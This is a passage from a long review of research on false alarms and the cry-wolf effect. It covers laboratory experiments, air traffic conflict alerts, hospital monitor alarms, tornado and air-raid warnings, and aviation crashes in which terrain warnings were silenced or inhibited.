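In the second experiment, students could open a menu and view an image of the heat inside the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their supply orders. Students checked most alarms in every group except the one where 90% were true, although the researchers had expected them to check mainly alarms of middling credibility. In the two groups with the least trustworthy alarms, only two students ignored more than half of the alarms, and none ignored 90% or more.

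Students therefore made better decisions when fewer of the alarms were true. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on 87% when 90% were true, because they then often obeyed without looking. The researchers had set the same penalty for reworking a good container as for passing a faulty one, so a 10% risk of either should have worried the students equally. In practice, they accepted the risk of reworking a good container but went to some trouble to avoid passing a faulty one. The story that they were running a chemical plant may have encouraged this. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following a machine than for one made by ignoring it.

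Checking left the students less time for supply orders. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 when they had no means of checking. A rough calculation from the payment scheme suggests that many of the checks weren't worth making. Each order earned 1.5 points, so at the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds were worth a little over one point. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. When only 10% of alarms were true, checking an alarm gained an average of 0.4 points over ignoring it. These students were more careful than the payment scheme justified, which is the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect predicts.

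The third experiment made checking take more work by having students inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. All groups checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

The fourth experiment added a third task, in which students opened and closed valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. Students with the least trustworthy alarms now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Those whose alarms were true 70% of the time mostly obeyed without checking. Checking remained the most common response only in the groups where 30% or 50% of alarms were true. The heavier workload therefore made students more likely both to ignore poor alarms and to obey fairly good ones without checking. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bliss and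 Dunn (2000), which also found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

The heavier workload had a large effect and the slower check a small one, which is a little surprising. Perhaps students in the third experiment could treat a check as a pause in a single routine job, while those in the fourth had to abandon two jobs at once. Whatever the reason, making a check quicker may achieve little if the people doing it have too much else to do.

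When an operator cannot check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues would take the decision away from the operator. If more than half of the alarms are true, they recommend automating the response, since a person would obey almost every alarm anyway. If most are false but a miss would be far more harmful than a false alarm, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time. Either policy prevents a cry-wolf effect, but under the second, every alarm still interrupts people.

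### Alarms that carry more information

A designer can also put some of the missing information into the alarm itself. A **likelihood alarm** has more than two states to show how probable the danger is. For instance, amber might mean a possible conflict and red a probable one. In theory, people could then respond to red at once and finish what they were doing before attending to amber, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice that a single alarm presents.

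The results are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe describe two earlier studies in which such alarms helped. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that they improved performance on the task with the alarm when a simultaneous tracking task was difficult. St. John and Manes (2002) found that they improved accuracy in a visual search, although participants had no other task. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, the three-state alert had no general benefit. At the neutral threshold it made tracking slightly worse, and pilots struggling with an unstable aircraft responded to conflicts more slowly with it.

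The accuracy of the alerts may explain part of this. At the neutral threshold, 81% of the most serious alerts in the three-state version were true, compared with 78% of the alerts in the ordinary version. At the low threshold the figures were 71% and 72%. The top level was therefore hardly more trustworthy than an ordinary alert, and about half of the middle-level alerts were false. The pilots had to interpret an additional signal but gained very little certainty from it. Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms have improved decisions significantly when people had no other source of information, but these pilots could also see the traffic for themselves.

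Lees and Lee (2007) studied how drivers responded to imperfect collision warnings and found that unnecessary but understandable alarms did less harm than unexplained ones. When a warning sounds because the car ahead has braked, and that car then turns off the road, the driver did not need the warning but can see what caused it. When the same warning sounds on an empty road, the driver can only conclude that the device is faulty.

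This is close to the difference between a nuisance alarm and a false alarm caused by a fault. A driver who can see what caused a warning still knows that the sensor works, and can learn when to discount it. An unexplained alarm gives the driver reason to doubt all the others. In most of the experiments described here, the false alarms were random errors with no cause that participants could have discovered, so the results may overstate the damage that a well-explained nuisance alarm would do. *Cry Wolf* (1984) already had a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining why false alarms occurred.

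### Students, small stakes and no off switch

Nearly all the participants were students, and even Wickens and Colcombe's pilots were still in training. Age may matter. Schuler and Yang cite an experiment by McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) in which workload affected younger adults' compliance with an aid but not older adults'. Students also have no professional duty to respond, no colleagues whose habits they might pick up and no supervisor who resents delays.

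Most participants had little at stake. Manzey and colleagues paid bonuses of up to €15, and Schuler and Yang paid up to $5. Only Breznitz's volunteers faced something unpleasant if they ignored a true warning. Manzey and colleagues penalized misses and false alarms equally, which they think may have made people more willing to ignore alarms than they would be in a real plant, where a miss can be far worse. They also note that responding took a single click, while responding to a real alarm can take a lot of work, so their students may have obeyed the better alarms more readily than real operators would. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

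The sessions were short, and danger was common. Manzey and colleagues' students worked through 100 containers in about 13 minutes, and in four of the five groups at least 18% of the containers were faulty. No participant spent months with an alarm that had never been right. The students in the first experiment also received an exact table of the system's errors, which few operators see. These conditions make it easier to learn how much to trust an alarm, so the experiments are better evidence of how people use that knowledge than of whether they would gain it at work.

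The experiments also provide much more evidence about inaccurate alarms than about burdensome ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the effort of checking, but obeying a true alarm always earned points. No participant was like the cook who finds a perfectly accurate interlock more trouble than it is worth. Participants who lost patience with an alarm could ignore it but could not switch it off as the Los Angeles controllers did, so it sounded again on the next trial and they had another chance to respond.

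## Field studies of alarms in daily use

Air traffic controllers, nurses and householders live with the same warnings for years, and some can silence the ones that annoy them. Studies of their behaviour therefore avoid the short sessions and low stakes of laboratory experiments. But the researchers do not control who gets false alarms. People who get many may also have more work, less training or weaker houses, and any of these confounders could explain what happens to them. They can produce an apparent cry-wolf effect or hide a real one.

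### Air traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They classified each alert as true or false, then looked at whether an aircraft changed its path, how long this took and whether the two aircraft lost the required separation. False alerts made up 47% of the total. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no slower to act on true ones and no more likely to do nothing, which suggests they had not learned to discount the alerts. Aircraft there did not lose separation more often either. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

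The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect, but a larger set of voice recordings supports its explanation. The FAA commissioned *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers listened to what controllers said around the time of 607 conflict alerts. Controllers said nothing relevant to pilots or colleagues in 62% of cases at centres that handle aircraft between airports, and in 44% at facilities closer to airports.

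None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, and many needed no answer, although those figures alone suggest that controllers were ignoring alerts on a large scale. About half of the aircraft involved at the en-route centres were military aircraft, training flights or others whose movements controllers had often arranged in advance. Nearly a third of the alerts there disappeared within 12 seconds, but a controller and a pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a conflict and steer out of it. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

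Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, while Wickens and colleagues counted 47% as false. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. An alert about a real conflict is not false, but it is a nuisance if the controller has already solved the conflict.

Allendoerfer and colleagues found no errors among 1,573 conflict alerts, but with a sample of that size the real rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. The incidents that worried the FAA may have been too rare to appear in the sample.

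Controllers in West Africa had much worse alerts. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that one system produced between January and November 2023. Three controllers checked the alerts and found that 313 (99.4%) were false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft. The system received its position both from radar and from the aircraft's own broadcasts, failed to match the two, and warned of a collision as if there were two aircraft. Controllers caused some of the other false alerts by closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace.

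Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 27% said they inhibited these alerts. The other 73% said they analysed each one before acknowledging it, although almost none of the alerts had ever been right. Also, 73% said that false alerts added to their workload. These are self-reports, and nobody timed the controllers, but most of them seem to have behaved like the laboratory students who could check their alarms, and to have used up attention doing so. There were no incidents during the period, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate alerts. Those who inhibited the alert therefore had no experience that would make them regret it.

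The midair collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025 shows that a quick response to an alarm can still be a poor one. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which Homendy chairs. A conflict alert was audible in the tower just over 20 seconds before the collision. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. They said they could see an aircraft, and he again approved their request to keep clear of it by eye.

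The rules called for a safety alert giving each aircraft the other's position and an instruction, such as to turn or climb. The controller asked a question instead, and Homendy attributes this weaker response mainly to workload and expectation. The controller was responsible for up to 12 aircraft, and helicopter crews who said they had traffic in sight had kept clear of it many times before. Asking a question also took less thought than composing an alert.

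False alarms may have contributed as well. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that conflict alerts were common at this tower, that desensitisation was "a concern", and that the alert looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Desensitisation is a plausible but unproven cause. The controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted his question, although a study that measured only reaction times would have recorded an excellent response.

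### Hospital monitors

Nurses usually can't see what set off an alarm. At the children's hospital in Philadelphia where the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues worked, a bedside monitor sounded in the patient's room and usually sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look to find out more.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) is based on 210 hours of video of 40 patients and 36 nurses, filmed with up to six cameras in each room. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms about the patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward.

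The two units had different kinds of useless alarms. In intensive care, about three-quarters of alarms were correct about the child's condition, so most of those that needed no action were nuisance alarms. On the ward, 61% of alarms were wrong about the child's condition, which can happen when movement disturbs a sensor.

To look for a cry-wolf effect, the researchers counted the non-actionable alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours. They then measured how long the nurse took to respond to that patient's next potentially critical alarm.

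| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Minutes until nurses had answered half of alarms | Minutes until they had answered three-quarters | Response time in the statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
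| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, nurses responded more and more slowly as useless alarms accumulated. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, and was slightly shorter in the group with the highest exposure to useless alarms. The average rose there because nurses left some alarms for a very long time. The highest-exposure groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

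Differences in workload could produce this pattern without a cry-wolf effect. Suppose nurses take 5 minutes to respond on quiet shifts and 15 on busy ones, regardless of how many alarms came before. Suppose also that 80% of the alarms that follow a calm two hours occur on quiet shifts, and 80% of those that follow a noisy two hours occur on busy shifts. The average response will then take 7 minutes after a calm period and 13 after a noisy one. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or illness.

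They then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours, which gave them enough data to adjust for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, about 1 in 235. This time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded, though other factors did.

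| Circumstance | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Any other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 min | More than two: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 min | No: 10.7 min |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |

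The difference between nurses with one patient and those with several shows how much workload matters. Most of the other rows seem to reflect sensible guesses about risk. A child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call out if something is wrong. Bonafide and his colleagues think that nurses use such cues to judge intuitively whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening. Direct observation of nine nurses on a general paediatric unit is consistent with this. Becker's Hospital Review reports that they chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because something about the situation was reassuring, such as a medical team already in the room.

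These guesses seem to be good. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives the average response to actionable alarms as under a minute. But part of that speed may come from how "actionable" is defined. If an alarm counts as actionable mainly because a nurse acted on it, a nurse who arrives after ten minutes may find that the problem has passed, and the alarm will then count as needing no action.

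The second study does not rule out a cry-wolf effect that builds up over a longer period. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. When only 1 alarm in 235 matters, a year is enough for nurses to learn that most can wait, and another thirty false alarms in an afternoon teach them little more. New nurses may also respond faster for other reasons, such as being less sure of their own judgement.

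A trial could settle more of this by reducing alarms on some wards, leaving others alone and comparing how quickly nurses respond. Neither of the Philadelphia studies changed the number of alarms, although the hospital says that Bonafide's team went on to design and test ways of reducing them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Setting the monitors to wait 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented most of these alarms. It would also have delayed every alarm for a baby in real trouble, but by much less than the ten minutes or so that nurses typically took to respond in Philadelphia.

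Even if a trial found that nurses responded faster with fewer alarms, there would be some doubt about the cause. Fewer alarms give nurses both more time and more reason to believe each one, and either could make them faster. The patient benefits either way, but the cause matters for predicting the effects of a different system, where false warnings are rare enough to take up little time but still damage trust.

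Surveys are even weaker evidence of cause and effect. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who reported more non-actionable alarms, less trust in alarms and more silencing of them also reported more "alarm fatigue". Nurses may silence alarms because they are tired of them, or nurses who are exhausted for other reasons may notice and resent every alarm.

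### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of the tornado warnings that the US National Weather Service issues are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period of the warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties since 1986 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after allowing for how frequent and strong the tornadoes were and how much notice people had.

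Forecasters have since become more cautious about issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters raised their threshold for warning but did not become more skilled. As usually happens with such a change, false alarms have fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that get a warning and the amount of notice people receive. This trade-off is worthwhile only if Simmons and Sutter's result arose because people had stopped heeding warnings.

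Their data can't show that directly, because casualty records don't include who took shelter. False alarms and deaths could also go together for another reason, as in the southeastern United States. Tornadoes there are often weak and short-lived, which raises concern about false alarms, and many people live in mobile homes, which give poor protection. A statistical model that left out housing would show more deaths where there were more false alarms, even if everybody took every warning seriously.

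In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents of counties that had had tornado warnings within the past month, asking what they had done in response. The county's actual false-alarm ratio helped to predict whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if the ratio affects behavior by making people doubt the warnings. People may pick up a habit of staying put without being able to say why, or the counties may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

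Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the Southeast and did not find the same link with behaviour. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Perhaps people who take shelter at every warning are more likely to remember the false alarms.

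The survey had little chance of detecting the benefit of a low false-alarm ratio, because few respondents lived where the ratio was low. The average ratio in their counties was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of respondents, every warning in the previous five years had been false. People may respond differently when half of warnings are true than when a tenth are, but one survey of places with such high ratios could hardly show it. The survey does show that many people say they still act on warnings that are nearly always false.

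One reason may be that residents cannot easily learn how unreliable the warnings are. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false, or publicises the yearly false-alarm ratio. The laboratory students who heard a buzzer after each mistake had far better information. Trainor and colleagues also found that people disagree about what a false alarm is. Some count a storm that turns and strikes elsewhere as a near miss, which may make them take the next warning more seriously. Acting on a warning that is true one time in eight is also rational when L, the loss from ignoring a true warning, includes a family's lives and the response is ten minutes in a hallway.

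### Air-raid alerts

During an air raid the danger is obvious, and the alerts can keep coming for years. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public Response to Government Alerts Saves Lives During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, used mobile phone location data to see how people moved when an alert sounded. People responded less as the war went on.

Phone records avoid the faulty memories and flattering answers that affect surveys, but a phone that doesn't move may belong to someone who is ignoring the alert or to someone who has moved to an inside corridor. If the most frightened people leave the country during a war, the average response also falls, even if nobody who stays has changed their behaviour.

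If the decline is real, false alarms are only one possible explanation. A correct alert can also seem useless to nearly everyone who hears it. Suppose an alert covers a million people, and the missile that follows endangers 500 of them. The authorities will count the alert as correct, but 99.95% of those who took shelter will have seen no benefit. Most people then learn the same thing from it as they would from a false alarm. Alerts for smaller areas might correct this.

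People may also stop responding because they are worn out. A family that spends every night in a cellar loses sleep and may be unfit for work, and these losses add up however accurate the alerts are. In the terms used earlier, C, the loss from responding, rises with each alert while the probability of danger stays the same. Other people get used to danger. They may believe that the missile is coming but no longer think that is reason enough to get out of bed. Better detection would not change their response, but a closer or more comfortable shelter might.

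### Why the settings disagree

How people respond to a warning they doubt depends a good deal on how easily they can check it. A controller who doubts a conflict alert can look at the two aircraft on a screen already in front of them. A nurse with four patients has to leave one to look at another, and a person in a mobile home at night may not be able to see a tornado at all. People who can check easily can distrust warnings and still act correctly on the true ones, while others have to guess from whatever else they know.

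Controllers also need the warning less. Keeping aircraft apart is their main task, and most of their responses to conflicts came before the alert, so a false alert couldn't weaken them. The nurse outside the room and the sleeping householder may know nothing until the alarm sounds, so ignoring it is much riskier for them. The good record of American controllers is therefore weak evidence that false alarms are harmless to people who rely on the alarm to learn of a problem.

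Confounding could affect the controllers' results too. Facilities with complicated traffic may have more false alerts and also more experienced staff, whose skill would hide any loss of trust. In a hospital, very sick children may set off more alarms and also get quicker attention, which would hide a cry-wolf effect, just as a busy shift can imitate one. Adjusting for experience or illness helps only if the researchers have measured it. But if years of useless alarms are what makes experienced nurses slow, adjusting for experience will remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

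## Aviation: silenced terrain warnings and an automatic system pilots accepted

After an aircraft crashes, investigators can spend months recovering switches from the wreckage, questioning the operator's other pilots and rerunning the flight in a simulator. Their report is often the best evidence of how a silenced warning contributed to a death, and of what crews at that company did on ordinary days. But it is poor evidence of how dangerous silencing is in general, because nobody opens an investigation when a crew silences a warning and lands safely.

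Two aircraft from Hageland Aviation, a commuter airline in Alaska, flew into high ground in 2013 and 2016, just under three years apart, apparently with their terrain warnings off. The crashes alone don't show how dangerous it was to silence the warnings, because nobody recorded how often pilots did so or knows how many aircraft would have crashed with the warnings on. According to the NTSB's report on the second crash, *Collision with Terrain* (2018), the company released about 55,000 flights a year. If its pilots silenced the warnings on a tenth of those flights, about one such flight in 8,000 ended in a crash. If they did so on half, it was about one in 41,000. At either rate, a pilot could silence the warnings hundreds of times without learning that doing so was dangerous.

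### The mountain near Togiak

On 2 October 2016, Hageland's Flight 3153, a single-engine Cessna, left the village of Quinhagak at 11:33 for Togiak with two pilots and one passenger. The pilots were flying by sight. At about 11:57 the aircraft hit a mountain ridge, probably in cloud, and all three people died.

The Cessna had a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which used GPS and a stored map of the ground to check the flight path ahead. It was designed to give a spoken caution about a minute before the aircraft reached dangerous terrain and the warning "pull up" about 30 seconds before. Away from airports, it also sounded whenever the aircraft was less than 700 feet above the ground. But the rules allowed Hageland's pilots to fly as low as 500 feet in daylight and good visibility, and low cloud often kept them from flying much higher. The alarm could therefore sound continuously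 while a pilot flew legally at 600 feet on a clear day with the ground in full view.

Honeywell, which made the warning system, simulated the flight from three recorded positions, six minutes apart. If the aircraft cruised level between them, it was 500 to 700 feet above the ground, and the system would have issued pull-up warnings for most of the flight.

A switch on the instrument panel silenced every TAWS alert, spoken and visual, until somebody pressed it again. Honeywell had provided the switch mainly for landings at airports missing from the system's database, and Honeywell's guide told pilots not to use it in normal operations. Hageland had no written policy on its use. Hageland's managers said pilots could silence the alerts when they could see they were clear of the terrain, and pilots routinely did.

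A second Hageland crew had left Quinhagak two minutes after the first and flown a similar route, also with the alerts silenced. They met unexpected fog, turned south over lower ground and landed safely. One of them later testified that she could not remember when they had switched the alerts back on. Flights like this normally don't appear in the evidence, and investigators learned of this one only because the aircraft ahead had crashed.

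The evidence about the first crew's switch is less direct. Investigators found it in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact could have moved it. The crash also destroyed the system's memory chip, and the aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder. Hageland's pilots routinely silenced the alerts, and this crew would otherwise have heard them almost continuously. The board reasonably inferred from this that the alerts were "likely inhibited" for most or all of the flight.

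In the simulation, which assumed a particular climb towards the ridge, the final caution would have come 46 seconds before impact and the "pull up" warning 36 seconds before. The board judged that this was enough time to escape. It would have been enough for a crew that rarely heard the warning, but a crew that had left the system on would already have heard "pull up" for much of the flight and might have been slow to notice that this warning was real.

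The board gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to climb or turn away at once when they lost sight of the ground. It listed Hageland's tolerance of the switch, poor training and weak FAA oversight as contributing factors. The crew also had a separate map display that could show nearby high ground in red, whatever the position of the switch. Before the first flight of the day, the company's flight controller had suggested flying on instruments, which would have kept the aircraft at a safe height, but the captain preferred to fly by sight.

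### Why the crews pressed the switch

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that at that altitude the pilots could not have listened to the alarm "without going crazy", and that "they had to inhibit it", according to an Associated Press report carried by infotel.ca (2018). In *Opening Statement*, his address to the board's meeting on the crash, he said that the technology had met "an operational reality that rendered it ineffective".

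The NTSB report cites Sorkin's 1988 article and attributes such disabling to the cry-wolf effect. That may be part of the explanation, but the testimony fits a simpler one, which doesn't require the pilots to have doubted the alarm. It was correct that the ground was within 700 feet, but they could already see that, and they silenced it because it was loud, continuous and redundant. With a more accurate sensor, it would have sounded just as often. The crews needed an alarm rule suited to the height at which they flew.

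Silencing the alarm in clear weather was also much less risky than leaving it silent afterwards. A pilot who can see a mountain gains little from a warning about it, but in cloud the same warning may be the last protection. The switch stayed where the pilot left it, so the alerts remained off in poor visibility unless the pilot remembered to turn them back on. One pilot said she did this on the approach to an airport, and she advised colleagues to keep a hand by the switch until they had passed the terrain. Another did it after landing.

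A bright white lamp lit up whenever the alerts were off, and Hageland's chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore". The board thought pilots might stop noticing the lamp if they used the switch on most flights, because it would be on so often. A pilot could also take over an aircraft without realizing that the previous crew had left the alerts off, and one of Hageland's senior pilots thought this might have happened to her. Honeywell recommended a self-test before every flight, which included checking the switch, but Hageland's pilots tested the system only before the first flight of the day.

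Hageland and the board disagreed about what should change. The chief pilot argued that flying at 500 feet was not "inherently unsafe", that hundreds of other operators had the same minimum, and that the problem was a warning standard that did not match the flying rules. The board replied that Hageland could not change the alarm's threshold but could have set a higher minimum altitude for its own flights. It wanted terrain alerts to be rare and taken seriously. Both arguments have some force. Flying higher would have stopped most of the nuisance alerts, but on days of low cloud Hageland would have had to cancel flights or use instrument routes, and more than two-thirds of its destinations lacked the equipment for those routes.

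### The earlier crashes and the slow repair

The Togiak crash was at least the fifth in Alaska in just over six years in which pilots had silenced their terrain alerts. The NTSB report lists four others.

| Date | Place | Aircraft | Type of TAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Aleknagik | DHC-3T Otter | Class B |
| November 2013 | Saint Mary's | Cessna 208B (Hageland) | Class B |
| June 2015 | Ketchikan | DHC-3 Otter (Promech Air) | Class B |
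| July 2015 | Juneau | Cessna 207A (SeaPort Airlines) | Class C |
| October 2016 | Togiak | Cessna 208B (Hageland) | Class B |

The Promech flight was a sightseeing tour, and the crash killed the pilot and all eight passengers. Former NTSB investigator Roger Cox writes in his Aviation Week column, *The Crosscheck*, that investigators found the warning system disabled by its inhibit switch. Pilots at Promech and other Alaskan operators complained that the alerts were continuous below 700 feet, and Cox says the pilots kept them off most of the time. In May 2017, after that investigation, the NTSB asked the FAA in recommendation A-17-35 to find ways of protecting low-flying aircraft without so many nuisance alerts. After the Togiak crash, the NTSB also asked for a design in which silenced alerts would not stay off indefinitely.

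The first remedy would give pilots less reason to press the switch, and the second would limit the harm when they did.

The FAA has made more progress with the first. It lowered the threshold for new models of the equipment from 700 to 500 feet, and in 2020 it allowed nine Alaskan carriers to use Class C equipment with a terrain display, which has smaller alerting thresholds than Class B. These changes should reduce nuisance alerts, but the aircraft that crashed at Juneau already had Class C equipment and its pilot had silenced it, so some pilots may find even the less sensitive version too much trouble.

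Moving the threshold is unlikely to help much. Head (2023), in *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts*, explains that engineers developed these systems for instrument flying, where being close to the ground always means that something has gone wrong. A pilot flying by sight may be close to the ground on purpose. Obeying an unnecessary warning can also be fatal. Head describes an air ambulance helicopter pilot who climbed into cloud and lost control in 2013, probably while responding to an obstacle alert.

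Progress on the inhibit switch has been slow. In March 2023 the FAA published a notice, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, which FAA guidance describes as not binding. In it, the FAA asked operators to review their training on the switch but, as Head points out, did not say what a good procedure would be.

In April 2024 the FAA asked a committee of RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, to require alerts that switch back on automatically after a pilot silences them. According to minutes published by RTCA (2024), resetting the alerts only when the aircraft was powered up would not have helped in some of the accidents, because the pilot had silenced them at the start of the flight that crashed. The system would have to detect when conditions had changed during a flight.

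By June 2025 the committee had concluded that it was not the time to change the standard, according to minutes from RTCA (2025). It stopped active work that September. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS) SC-231 (Rev 9)* (2025), the committee will look at the question again when the FAA settles its plans for a ground collision avoidance system, or in June 2028, ten years after the board asked for a switch that did not stay off.

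### Guam: a warning the controllers never received

When Korean Air Flight 801 crashed on Guam on 6 August 1997, the FAA had already decided to silence an alarm for everyone, whereas in Alaska each crew had at least made that decision itself.

The Boeing 747 was approaching the island's airport at night in rain. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down a steady slope to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, levelling off at set heights. They descended too early and hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

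Guam's air traffic controllers had a radar system with a minimum safe altitude warning, which compares an aircraft's reported height with the height of the terrain and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The controller can then warn the crew by radio. In its 2000 report on the accident, the NTSB found that the FAA had deliberately inhibited the warning to limit nuisance alerts. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but the FAA had blocked alerts within 54 nautical miles of its centre. Alerts still worked only in the one-mile-wide outer ring, which made up less than 4% of the area and was not near the airport.

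The board calculated that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, early enough to warn the crew. It found that the probable cause was the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It listed the inhibition of the warning, and the FAA's failure to manage the system properly, as a contributing factor. As at Togiak, the missing warning was only one of several protections. The aircraft's own equipment worked, calling out the height and an excessive rate of descent in the last half minute, but the crew began to abandon the approach too late.

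The FAA's decision at Guam did more lasting damage than a pilot switching off a warning, because it removed both the nuisance alerts and the protection for every flight and every shift. The FAA's inspections did not lead it to restore them. A controller on duty that night could not have chosen to pay more attention to low-altitude alerts because of the weather, since none would appear. The American controllers who tolerated frequent conflict alerts could still act on a true one.

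The accident does not show that the original alerts were tolerable. If they sounded for aircraft on normal approaches, controllers might have learned to disregard them, and the crash might have happened anyway. But the FAA could have looked for a narrower fix, such as adjusting the warning heights along normal approach paths.

### A system that waits until the last moment

The civil technology that the RTCA committee is waiting for originated in fighter aircraft. NASA adapted fighter safety technology into a civil warning tool (RTCA, 2020). The military version, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), also takes the controls and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

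The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 because warnings could not prevent some of its worst accidents. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness when blood drains from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm. A pilot may also become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target to notice the warning.

The system's computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling its wings level and pulling up hard. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. As long as the recovery would clear the ground, the system does not intervene. When further delay would make the recovery unsafe, it takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Markers on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. The pilot can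 override a recovery or switch the system off.

The developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their job, and a system that took the controls during a normal attack would be dangerous. Pilots would also have good reason to switch it off, and then it would prevent no collisions. The developers therefore accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in exchange for very few unwanted recoveries.

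Waiting makes this possible. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives and in one of them the pilot has passed out. An alarm that sounded ten seconds before impact might go off in thousands of those dives, nearly all of them under control. By the last second or two, almost every conscious pilot will have pulled up. If only one conscious pilot has not, a system that waits until then will act twice and be right once. Its sensor is no better than the alarm's, but a far larger share of the dives in which it acts are dangerous.

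A warning has to come earlier, because a person needs time to hear it, understand it and respond. The equipment at Togiak had to warn pilots up to a minute ahead, when a pilot flying by sight would usually have avoided the terrain without help. An automatic system takes control itself, so it doesn't need to allow for that delay. Its developers could therefore make it intrude only rarely, even though taking control might seem more intrusive than giving a warning.

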